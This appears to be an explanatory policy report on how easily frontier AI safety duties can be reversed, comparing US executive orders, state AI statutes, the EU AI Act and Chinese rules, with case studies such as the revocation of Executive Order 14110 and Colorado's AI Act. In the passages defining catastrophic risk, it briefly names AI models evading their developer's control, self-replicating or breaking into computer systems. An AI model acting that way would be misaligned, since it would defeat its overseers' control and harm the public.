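# How easily executive orders, statutes, EU regulations and Chinese departmental rules can be reversed

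## What counts as reversing a rule, and which legal forms now hold frontier safety duties?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023, several governments have placed legal obligations on the companies that develop them, to reduce the risk of severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A frontier safety duty is an obligation of this kind, such as a requirement to publish a safety framework, test a model or report incidents.

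The rules on these companies take several legal forms. US presidents issue executive orders, written directives to the federal executive branch, and US state legislatures pass statutes. The European Union has adopted a regulation, a law that binds in every member state without national legislation. Chinese ministries issue departmental rules (*bumen guizhang*), which bind companies but rank low among Chinese laws. A president can cancel an order with a signature, whereas an EU regulation changes only when several institutions agree on a new text. This difference matters because rule-makers usually want their rules to last longer than their own time in power.

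### Five ways to undo a duty

A reversal is any change that removes or weakens a duty, and repeal is the simplest form. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. President Clinton reversed the order in February 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). All three reversals came within weeks of an inauguration and without a vote in Congress.

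Amendment leaves a law in force but changes what it requires or whom it covers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 Congress kept that regime but raised the main threshold to $250 billion, which exempted many mid-sized banks.

Legislators can also delay a rule without changing the duties it imposes. The EU's deforestation regulation of 2023 obliges companies to show that their coffee, cocoa and timber do not come from recently cleared land. Large companies were due to comply from the end of December 2024, but that month the EU's legislators gave them another year.

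A higher law can override a lower one without repealing it. Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food took effect on 1 July 2016. By the end of that month, Congress had passed and President Obama had signed a federal labelling law that barred states from keeping their own labelling rules. In the United States, when federal law overrides state law in this way, it is called preemption.

Finally, officials can decline to enforce a rule. In August 2013, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to leave most marijuana businesses alone if they complied with a state law allowing the drug, even though federal law still banned it. A later attorney general withdrew that guidance in January 2018, and neither decision changed the statute.

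The damage a reversal does depends more on its size and timing than on its legal name. A one-year delay is a modest concession in forestry, but in AI, where companies release new frontier models several times a year, whole generations of models can be released before the duty takes effect. Delay is also easier to defend in public than repeal, since its supporters don't have to argue that the duty is a bad idea.

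### Rank and veto players

A rule's rank determines which other laws can override it. In US federal law, the Constitution ranks above statutes, and statutes rank above executive orders. A valid order has the force of law, but its authority must come from the Constitution or from a power that Congress has delegated to the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can pass legislation to change or revoke an order based on delegated power. The president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

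A state statute ranks just below its state's constitution but gives way to valid federal law. The California Legislature's AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

An EU regulation ranks below the EU treaties and above the law of every member state, so a national court that finds a conflict must set the national law aside. Delegated acts rank below the regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses them to change non-essential parts of a law when that law gives it the power to do so. A Chinese departmental rule ranks below the constitution, the laws of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.

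To judge how hard a rule is to change, one has to count its veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change, rather than rely on its rank alone. An executive order has one, the president. A state statute normally has three: two legislative chambers and a governor, although a large enough majority in the legislature can override the governor's veto. Changing an EU regulation under the ordinary legislative procedure requires a proposal from the Commission, after which the directly elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree on one text. For a Chinese departmental rule, the only formal veto players are the ministry or ministries that issued it, but the wishes of the Communist Party leadership matter more than this suggests. One would expect a rule with more veto players to last longer, though a large body of research complicates that expectation.

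### How power changes hands

Political turnover is a change in who holds power or in what they want. Americans elect a president every four years, next in November 2028. The Congressional Research Service found that new presidents have issued more orders in their first week and first 100 days since the start of this century, probably because their staff draft them before the inauguration.

California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI statutes, all held elections for governor in November 2026. Gavin Newsom, who signed California's law, could not run again because of term limits.

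EU turnover is more gradual. Voters elect the Parliament every five years, most recently in June 2024, and a new Commission takes office for a similar term. The Council has no general election, and its membership changes slightly whenever one of the 27 member states changes government, so its majority can change considerably between European elections.

China has no competitive national elections, and political turnover there consists mostly of shifts in what the leadership wants. Regulators began a harsh campaign against the country's internet companies in late 2020, but by 2023, with Xi Jinping still in power, officials were courting the same companies as a source of growth.

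US policy can also change without an election. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes such a change within a single administration. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's order on AI safety testing after taking office in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. Six months later, amid alarm over new models' hacking abilities, he signed another order that invites developers to show the government their models before release.

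### What the rules require in December 2026

The most recent order is Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and section 3(c) rules out reading the provisions as authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance. The measuring process covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control.

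Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, but warn that it could lose ground in competing for government contracts and early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can hardly judge how the scheme works.

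The administration has also shown that it can compel a developer to act. In mid-June, as 高 reported, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to force Anthropic to take two of its top models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, and officials approved each partner's access individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this "soft compliance", a system in which companies cannot realistically refuse. This power is considerable, but it applies to particular companies at particular moments and creates no standing duty that a later president would have to repeal.

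An executive order can impose binding duties. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, led to mandatory reporting by developers before President Trump revoked it. The order of June 2026 imposes no duties on developers, about catastrophic risk or anything else, so it matters little for those duties whether the order lasts. Congress has not passed a frontier safety statute, although Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September.

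Binding American duties therefore come from the states. California's SB 53 dates from 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

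The three laws share most of their wording. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", with annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

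- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The states require less of companies than these definitions might suggest. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. No regulator approves the framework or the model. The developer may also change its framework if it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a justification. Its commitments can therefore become weaker without any change to the statute.

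New York and Illinois go further than California in some respects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, against California's 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can add its own reporting requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the framework and audit duties start only in 2028.

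Large fines under the state AI safety laws depend on each state's attorney general, an elected official, choosing to go to court. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that only attorneys general can enforce these laws and that private citizens cannot sue. In New York, and in the Illinois senate text, however, an agency can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

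The EU's AI Act regulates more of how companies handle their models. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that these risks include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

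These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The AI Omnibus, the Act's first amendment, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change those two dates. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, according to the article-by-article account in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines are capped at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company at the American revenue threshold of $500 million, 3% is $15 million, fifteen times the most that California can seek for one violation.

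But the Act contains little detail on how to do this. Much of that detail is in a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. According to the European Parliament timeline, by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested the formal technical standards that would give a company following them a legal presumption of compliance.

China's main instrument is the interim measures on generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. Companies whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice they do this before launch, which gives Chinese officials a checkpoint that no American state has. Officials use it mostly to control content. The measures require output to reflect "core socialist values" and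 forbid, among other things, incitement to subvert the state. The technical standard TC260-003 (2024), which guides the assessments, lists 31 risks in categories such as banned content, discrimination and infringement of personal rights. Chinese authorities have written about losing control of AI, notably in a governance framework of September 2025, but that framework is not binding. The measures contain no specific binding duty on catastrophic risk, so keeping them in force would do little to protect against it.

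| Instrument | What developers must do | Incident reports | Independent audit | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; they may offer access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None | None | None | 2 June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
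| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
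| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Without undue delay | None in the Act, but the Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Assess security and file algorithms; keep illegal content out | Report illegal content; no fixed deadline | None | None of their own; penalties come from other laws | 15 August 2023 |

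As the last column shows, only California and the EU have binding duties about catastrophic risk in force in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect within weeks, but the Illinois audits, the strictest check in any of the three state laws, are more than a year away. Because those audits have not started, opponents only need another delay to stop them.

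## How does a US president undo an earlier executive order, and what survives?

A president undoes an earlier executive order by signing a new one that names the old order and revokes it. The change can take effect on signature. Federal law requires the government to print orders in the Federal Register, its official gazette, but the Congressional Research Service notes that waiting for publication does not delay the order. None of the three presidents who reversed the union-notice order had to hold a hearing or explain why the previous president was wrong.

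### Where the power comes from and what limits it

Whether an order rests directly on the Constitution or on a statute hardly matters to a successor, because a new president inherits both kinds of power and can decline to use either. President Truman acted under his constitutional power as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948, while many of the orders covering federal workers during the COVID-19 pandemic relied on particular statutes. The distinction matters more to Congress, which may have to override a veto to take back a statutory power and has far less say over a constitutional one.

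Courts can strike down an order that has no legal basis, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills. But courts seldom have grounds to make a president keep a predecessor's order, because if the law let the first president choose whether to act, it normally lets the next one stop. Modern orders also end with a standard clause saying they create no legally enforceable rights, so a citizen can't sue to keep an old order in force.

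Occasionally a statute lets a president do something without clearly letting the next one undo it. A 1953 law allows presidents to withdraw parts of the seabed from oil leasing but does not expressly let them reopen those areas. Trump tried in 2017 to reopen areas that Obama had closed, and in 2019 a federal judge in Alaska ruled that only Congress could do so. An appeals court later set that ruling aside because Biden had closed the areas again and there was nothing left to decide. Congress has never given presidents a one-way power of this kind for AI safety.

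The other limit is that Congress controls the money a president may need to undo a policy. In his first week in office, Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay detention camp closed within a year. Congress then barred the government from spending money to move detainees to the United States, and the camp is still open. This limit protects an old policy only when ending it costs money. A president needs no funding to stop collecting reports from AI companies, for example.

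### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its text told federal agencies what to study, write or buy, but section 4.2 placed a frontier safety duty on developers. The version in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report on:

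- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication.

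Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California, New York and Illinois later put in their statutes. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence. The order used only the government's power under the Act to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Developers had to report their test results, but the order didn't let officials block the release of a model that did badly.

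On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The survey was a single request, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so the department proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to tell Commerce about any training run or cluster above the threshold that it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

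The burden was small. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computing power used for "all or virtually all models in use". The rule would have mattered mainly for later models, trained after Biden left office.

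The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that the rule would have carried possible civil and criminal penalties, unlike the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. After reading the public comments, it thought that a court challenge was unlikely and that the duty was "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped it. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration, and Commerce never made the rule final.

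### What lapsed, what took longer and what survived

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to revoke it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order in one line, as the 59th of 78 orders and memoranda. The document's opening section criticises Biden's policies on diversity, the border and the climate but doesn't mention AI. It gives no reason for cancelling the main federal safety duty on AI developers, nor does any other part of the document, and no law required Trump to give one.

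From then on, Commerce had no instruction to collect reports. Trump also froze federal rule-making that day, which stalled Commerce's proposed rule. According to the law firm Covington (2025), agencies had to withdraw unpublished rules they had already sent for publication, and to consider delaying recently published ones by 60 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the freeze also stopped agencies from proposing new rules while the administration reviewed them. Commerce's rule imposed no duties because it was only a proposal, so the administration could end it by doing nothing.

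Trump left the underlying legal powers in place. Commerce had based its rule on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 order in which Obama delegated powers under that Act to the department. Trump did not revoke the 2012 order, so Commerce could still have sent AI companies a mandatory survey on 21 January 2025. Biden's order had also used a separate emergency power, over foreign hackers, to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, the White House (2025) reported that the order was gone but the emergency continued. A later president could use such powers again, though most of the Defense Production Act will expire unless Congress renews it.

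Undoing what agencies had already done under Biden's order took more work. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, required three White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and directive that stemmed from Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI "dominance", but only as "consistent with applicable law". If they couldn't finish at once, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. Such exemptions can let an administration weaken a rule before it finishes repealing it.

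The same order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, 60 days to revise two memos, one on how federal agencies use AI and the other on how they buy it. The replacements came on 3 April 2025, ten days late, and kept more of the old requirements than the rhetoric of January had suggested. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems and apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses. One reason is that laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 require the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and require agencies to keep inventories. The memos bind agencies, not developers, but the survival of these requirements suggests that the reporting duty would have been much harder to remove if it had been set by statute.

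The work that agencies had finished under the order survived best. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected completed documents to outlast the order unless the new administration objected to something specific. These documents included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on managing the risks of generative AI. The guidance was voluntary, so withdrawing it would not have freed any company from an obligation. The government's AI Safety Institute also survived, with a new name and a changed mission. Officials kept companies' answers to the January 2024 survey, although these contained little information about later models.

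So the part that bound developers ended first. To restore it, a president would have to sign a new order and wait for the Commerce Department to act. Last time, the department took almost three months to send a survey and more than ten months to propose a rule.

### Would a finished rule have held?

If Commerce had finished its rule in time, revoking Biden's order would not have removed it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 treats repealing a rule as rule-making, so an agency must normally publish its proposal, take public comments, answer the important ones and give reasons for its final decision. Rules under the Defense Production Act follow a lighter procedure, which also normally includes at least 30 days for comments. Anyone harmed by the repeal can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the 1946 Act does not apply to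 the president, so Trump, unlike an agency repealing a rule, could revoke an order without giving reasons.

Courts enforce the duty to give reasons. In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the repeal because the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags.

The best-known recent case concerns Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that lets people brought to the United States illegally as children live and work there. The homeland security secretary created it by memorandum in 2012, without public comment. Trump's acting secretary announced its end in September 2017, relying on the attorney general's view that it was illegal. In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled against the administration by five votes to four. Everyone agreed that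 the department could end the programme, but the Court found that it had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping benefits such as work permits. The department had also ignored how much some 700,000 people had built their lives around the policy. As a result, DACA outlasted Trump's first term.

The reporting rule would have been easier to repeal than DACA, because nobody plans a career or a mortgage around a company's quarterly report to Commerce. The reports were also confidential, so ending them would not have caused any member of the public an injury that a court would readily recognise. The companies subject to the rule would have had no reason to sue to keep it. A badly reasoned repeal might therefore have stood because nobody had the right to challenge it. A rule that made developers publish their test results would have had more potential defenders, such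 as researchers and customers who used the results.

If Commerce had finished the rule it proposed in September 2024, Congress could also have cancelled it. The Congressional Review Act allows Congress to cancel a recently finished rule by simple majorities in both chambers, with the president's signature and without a Senate filibuster. In early 2025 this covered rules finished since about August 2024, and Republicans controlled both chambers. Cancellation would have barred Commerce, even under later presidents, from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passed a new law.

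Agencies can skip the comment procedure for "good cause", and in April 2025 Trump told them to use that exception to repeal rules that they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. Courts can reject this use of the exception, but only after someone sues. A final rule would probably have kept the reporting duty in force for only another year or two, but that would still have been worthwhile because several generations of frontier models would have come out in that time.

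### How often presidents revoke orders

Executive orders often stay formally in place after the party that issued them loses the White House, although Biden's did not. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, studied nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and 18 January 2021 and found that presidents had never formally revoked about 75% of them.

Their work extends an earlier study by the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017), who analysed orders from 1937 to 2013. Thrower predicted that political disagreement would lead presidents to revoke the orders whose policies are furthest from their own, such as those issued by a president of the other party or under unified government, when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Thrower reasoned that presidents who face a hostile Congress issue more moderate orders, which later presidents can tolerate. The evidence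 strongly supported the predictions based on disagreement.

Lowande and Poznansky asked how much a president can still change by revoking an order. Revocation does not recover land the government has already sold or make a declassified document secret again. They classed an order as having hard-to-undo outcomes if it released assets or personnel that the government could not recover, physically moved or altered property, or designated assets or personnel for a specific purpose. They did not count creating a commission or asking for recommendations, even if something permanent might follow.

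A computer search for set phrases classified 63% of the orders. People read and classified the rest without knowing the date or the president, and two readers agreed 89% of the time. About 41% of all orders met the definition. Presidents had revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others.

The two political scientists then estimated the chance that an order would be undone during the next full presidential term, excluding ceremonial orders such as those creating medals. The average was 11%. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, about 3 points higher when the order dated from a period of unified government, and 6.6 points lower when the order's outcomes were hard to undo. Party turnover seemed to matter mostly for orders whose effects a successor could still change, but the difference between these orders and the rest was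 too uncertain to confirm this.

Even with the full effect of a change of party added to the average, the chance of revocation in the next term is only about 15%. That figure is a poor guide to the fate of a prominent order that the other party has campaigned against, because the data also include thousands of orders on matters such as pay scales and the management of public land. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, even though Republicans controlled the House of Representatives when he signed it, which on Thrower's reasoning counted in its favour.

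Formal revocation is also an imperfect measure of whether a policy lasts. An order counts as active even if officials have ignored it for decades, which makes orders look more durable than they are. An order's effects can also outlast its revocation. In 2015 Obama recalled grenade launchers, bayonets and tracked armoured vehicles that the military had passed on to local police. The police returned them within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped most of them. In Michigan, the National Guard destroyed the old armoured vehicles in target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the equipment was gone, so the revocation was a gesture to supporters. The value of controlled military equipment in police hands went on falling slightly, from $1.17 billion to $1.13 billion by the end of 2018.

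An order is also at risk when the presidency stays with the same party. Presidents of the same party as the issuer carried out most of the revocations in the data, and in 29% of cases the president who signed the order revoked it. Many of these revocations were probably housekeeping, but a successor from the same party may also want a different policy.

By these criteria, a reporting duty is close to the least durable thing a president can order, because it doesn't sell, move or set aside anything. It works only if officials keep sending questions, reading the answers and pursuing companies that don't reply, and a successor can stop all of that at once. Some results last, such as the information already collected and the officials' expertise. But information about frontier models ages quickly, so a government that stops asking soon knows little about the models that matter. Modern orders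 in general are more like this than older ones. Until the early 1950s, most orders directly changed what happened to government assets or staff, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has.

A president who wanted lasting effects could order officials to publish the test results they receive, if the law allowed it, or to build secure testing facilities. A successor could not make published results secret again and might hesitate to abandon expensive facilities. But neither step would keep the duty on developers in force.

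### Pre-release review returns without the duty

Under Trump, the government later revived some of what he had dismantled by again seeking early access to AI models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. These agreements were voluntary, so they were never part of the reporting duty. On 5 May 2026, as the accounting firm EY noted, the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced new voluntary agreements with several leading developers. The government had not restored any duty to report on models.

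An executive order was supposed to follow on 21 May. Several companies planned to send executives to the signing, but Trump called it off hours before it was due to start, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he disliked the text and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described one concession to such worries, a cut in the requested period of pre-release access from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the final order. Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony.

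Even the longer draft was voluntary. Members of the administration disagreed about how much to ask of companies, but none of them appears to have proposed bringing back compulsory reports. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's fact sheet on the new order, still listed the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among the president's achievements. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review".

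The new scheme offers the government more than Biden's 2023 order did in one respect, because officials can examine a model themselves instead of relying on a company's account of its own tests. This helps with the cyber risks the scheme covers, as long as companies take part.

Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026. It makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Unlike his December 2025 order against state AI laws, it concerns vocabulary, and a successor could drop it without affecting anyone's safety.

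The more important document that day was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent board committee should oversee the whole system and see that the company fixes any problems.

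| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on developers | Yes, through Commerce's power to demand information | No | No |
| Main risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; models breaking into systems |
| What the government receives | Reports and test results | Early access to the model | Nothing specified |
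| Who can end a developer's participation | The president | The president or the developer | The developer |

The accord's written terms go further than Biden's order did, and they include outside audits well before those in Illinois begin. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Until that happens, a future president has nothing to revoke, and a court could not punish a company for stopping the audits.

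## How hard is it for a US state to repeal or weaken its own AI statute?

A state repeals or amends a statute the same way it passed it, with a bill that both chambers of the legislature approve and the governor signs. Repealing a duty normally takes no more votes than creating it did. Legislators don't have to give reasons or answer public comments, as an agency does when it repeals a rule.

### Votes, vetoes and calendars

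| State | Votes to pass a bill | Votes to override a veto | Democratic seats after the 2024 elections | Regular session in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 41 of 80 in the Assembly, 21 of 40 in the Senate | 54 and 27 (two thirds) | 60 and 30 | Opens 7 December 2026; bills can pass until mid-September |
| New York | 76 of 150 in the Assembly, 32 of 63 in the Senate | 100 and 42 (two thirds) | 103 and 41 | January to early June |
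| Illinois | 60 of 118 in the House, 30 of 59 in the Senate | 71 and 36 (three fifths) | 78 and 40 | January to 31 May, with a short session in autumn to consider vetoes |

Democrats also held all three governorships going into the November 2026 elections. No realistic result could have given Republicans the votes to repeal the frontier AI laws alone. They would have needed to gain 21 seats in the California Assembly, 29 in the New York Assembly and 20 in the Illinois House, plus large gains in the three state senates, in a midterm year with a Republican president.

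A governor who dislikes a safety law can veto bills that would strengthen it but cannot repeal it without the legislature. If the governor supports the law, he or she can veto a bill to repeal or weaken it. California's legislature last overrode a veto in 1979, so in practice a governor's veto there is final.

Effective-date rules and legislative schedules can also delay a reversal. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to treat it as urgent. In Illinois, a bill passed after 31 May needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber to take effect before the following June. A governor can avoid waiting for the next regular session by calling a special one, as Colorado's did in 2025.

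### Colorado replaces its AI Act before it starts

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, and two years later it replaced the law before it had taken effect. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout, and Jared Polis, a Democrat, was governor. The Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored the original law, the bill that delayed it and the bill that replaced it.

The 2024 Act regulated "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and did not single out frontier models. According to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The businesses also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and review each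 system every year. If they discovered that a system had discriminated, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. The House passed it by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, and Governor Polis signed it on 17 May. His administration had urged Rodriguez to settle for a task force instead. Polis signed "with reservations", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, and warned of a "complex compliance regime". In his signing letter, he asked legislators to refine the law before it took effect in February 2026, so the campaign to change the Act had the governor's support from the day he signed it.

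Businesses had more than 20 months to prepare for the Act, and their lobbyists could use that time to seek changes. The Kiowa County Press reported that a task force looked for a compromise for about a year, but the 2025 regular session ended in May with the Act unchanged. A last-minute attempt to delay its start also failed.

Polis then added AI to the agenda of a special session in August 2025, which he had called mainly to close a state budget gap. As introduced on 21 August, Rodriguez's new bill (Colorado General Assembly, *A Bill for an Act*) would have replaced the 2024 provisions with different transparency rules. By Sunday night, according to The Colorado Sun (2025), a deal with consumer advocates and the technology industry seemed close. It had fallen apart by Monday morning, and Rodriguez cut the bill down to a new start date of 30 June 2026 for the Act. The House passed it by 48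 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3. Polis signed it on 28 August, a week after its introduction and 15 months after he had signed the original Act.

Almost all the votes against the delay came from Democrats who thought the legislature was giving in to technology companies. Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the bill and accused those companies of refusing any liability. Legislators on both sides of the failed deal could vote for a delay because it postponed the argument. The delay also left the industry better off than if the talks had never happened, since the Act would otherwise have taken effect in February.

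Late in 2025 Polis convened another task force, this time of technology companies, business groups, labour organisations and progressive groups. It worked for about six months, according to the Colorado House Democrats, and wrote most of the replacement.

Before legislators introduced that bill, Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act as unconstitutional. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later a magistrate judge granted a pause that xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly requested.

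The terms of the pause, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), are generous to companies. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser finishes writing rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. Weiser cannot investigate violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after its ruling. The order also covers any replacement for the Act passed in the 2026 session. Weiser, who is responsible for enforcing the Act, had agreed not to do so for the time being, and the court had not found anything wrong with it.

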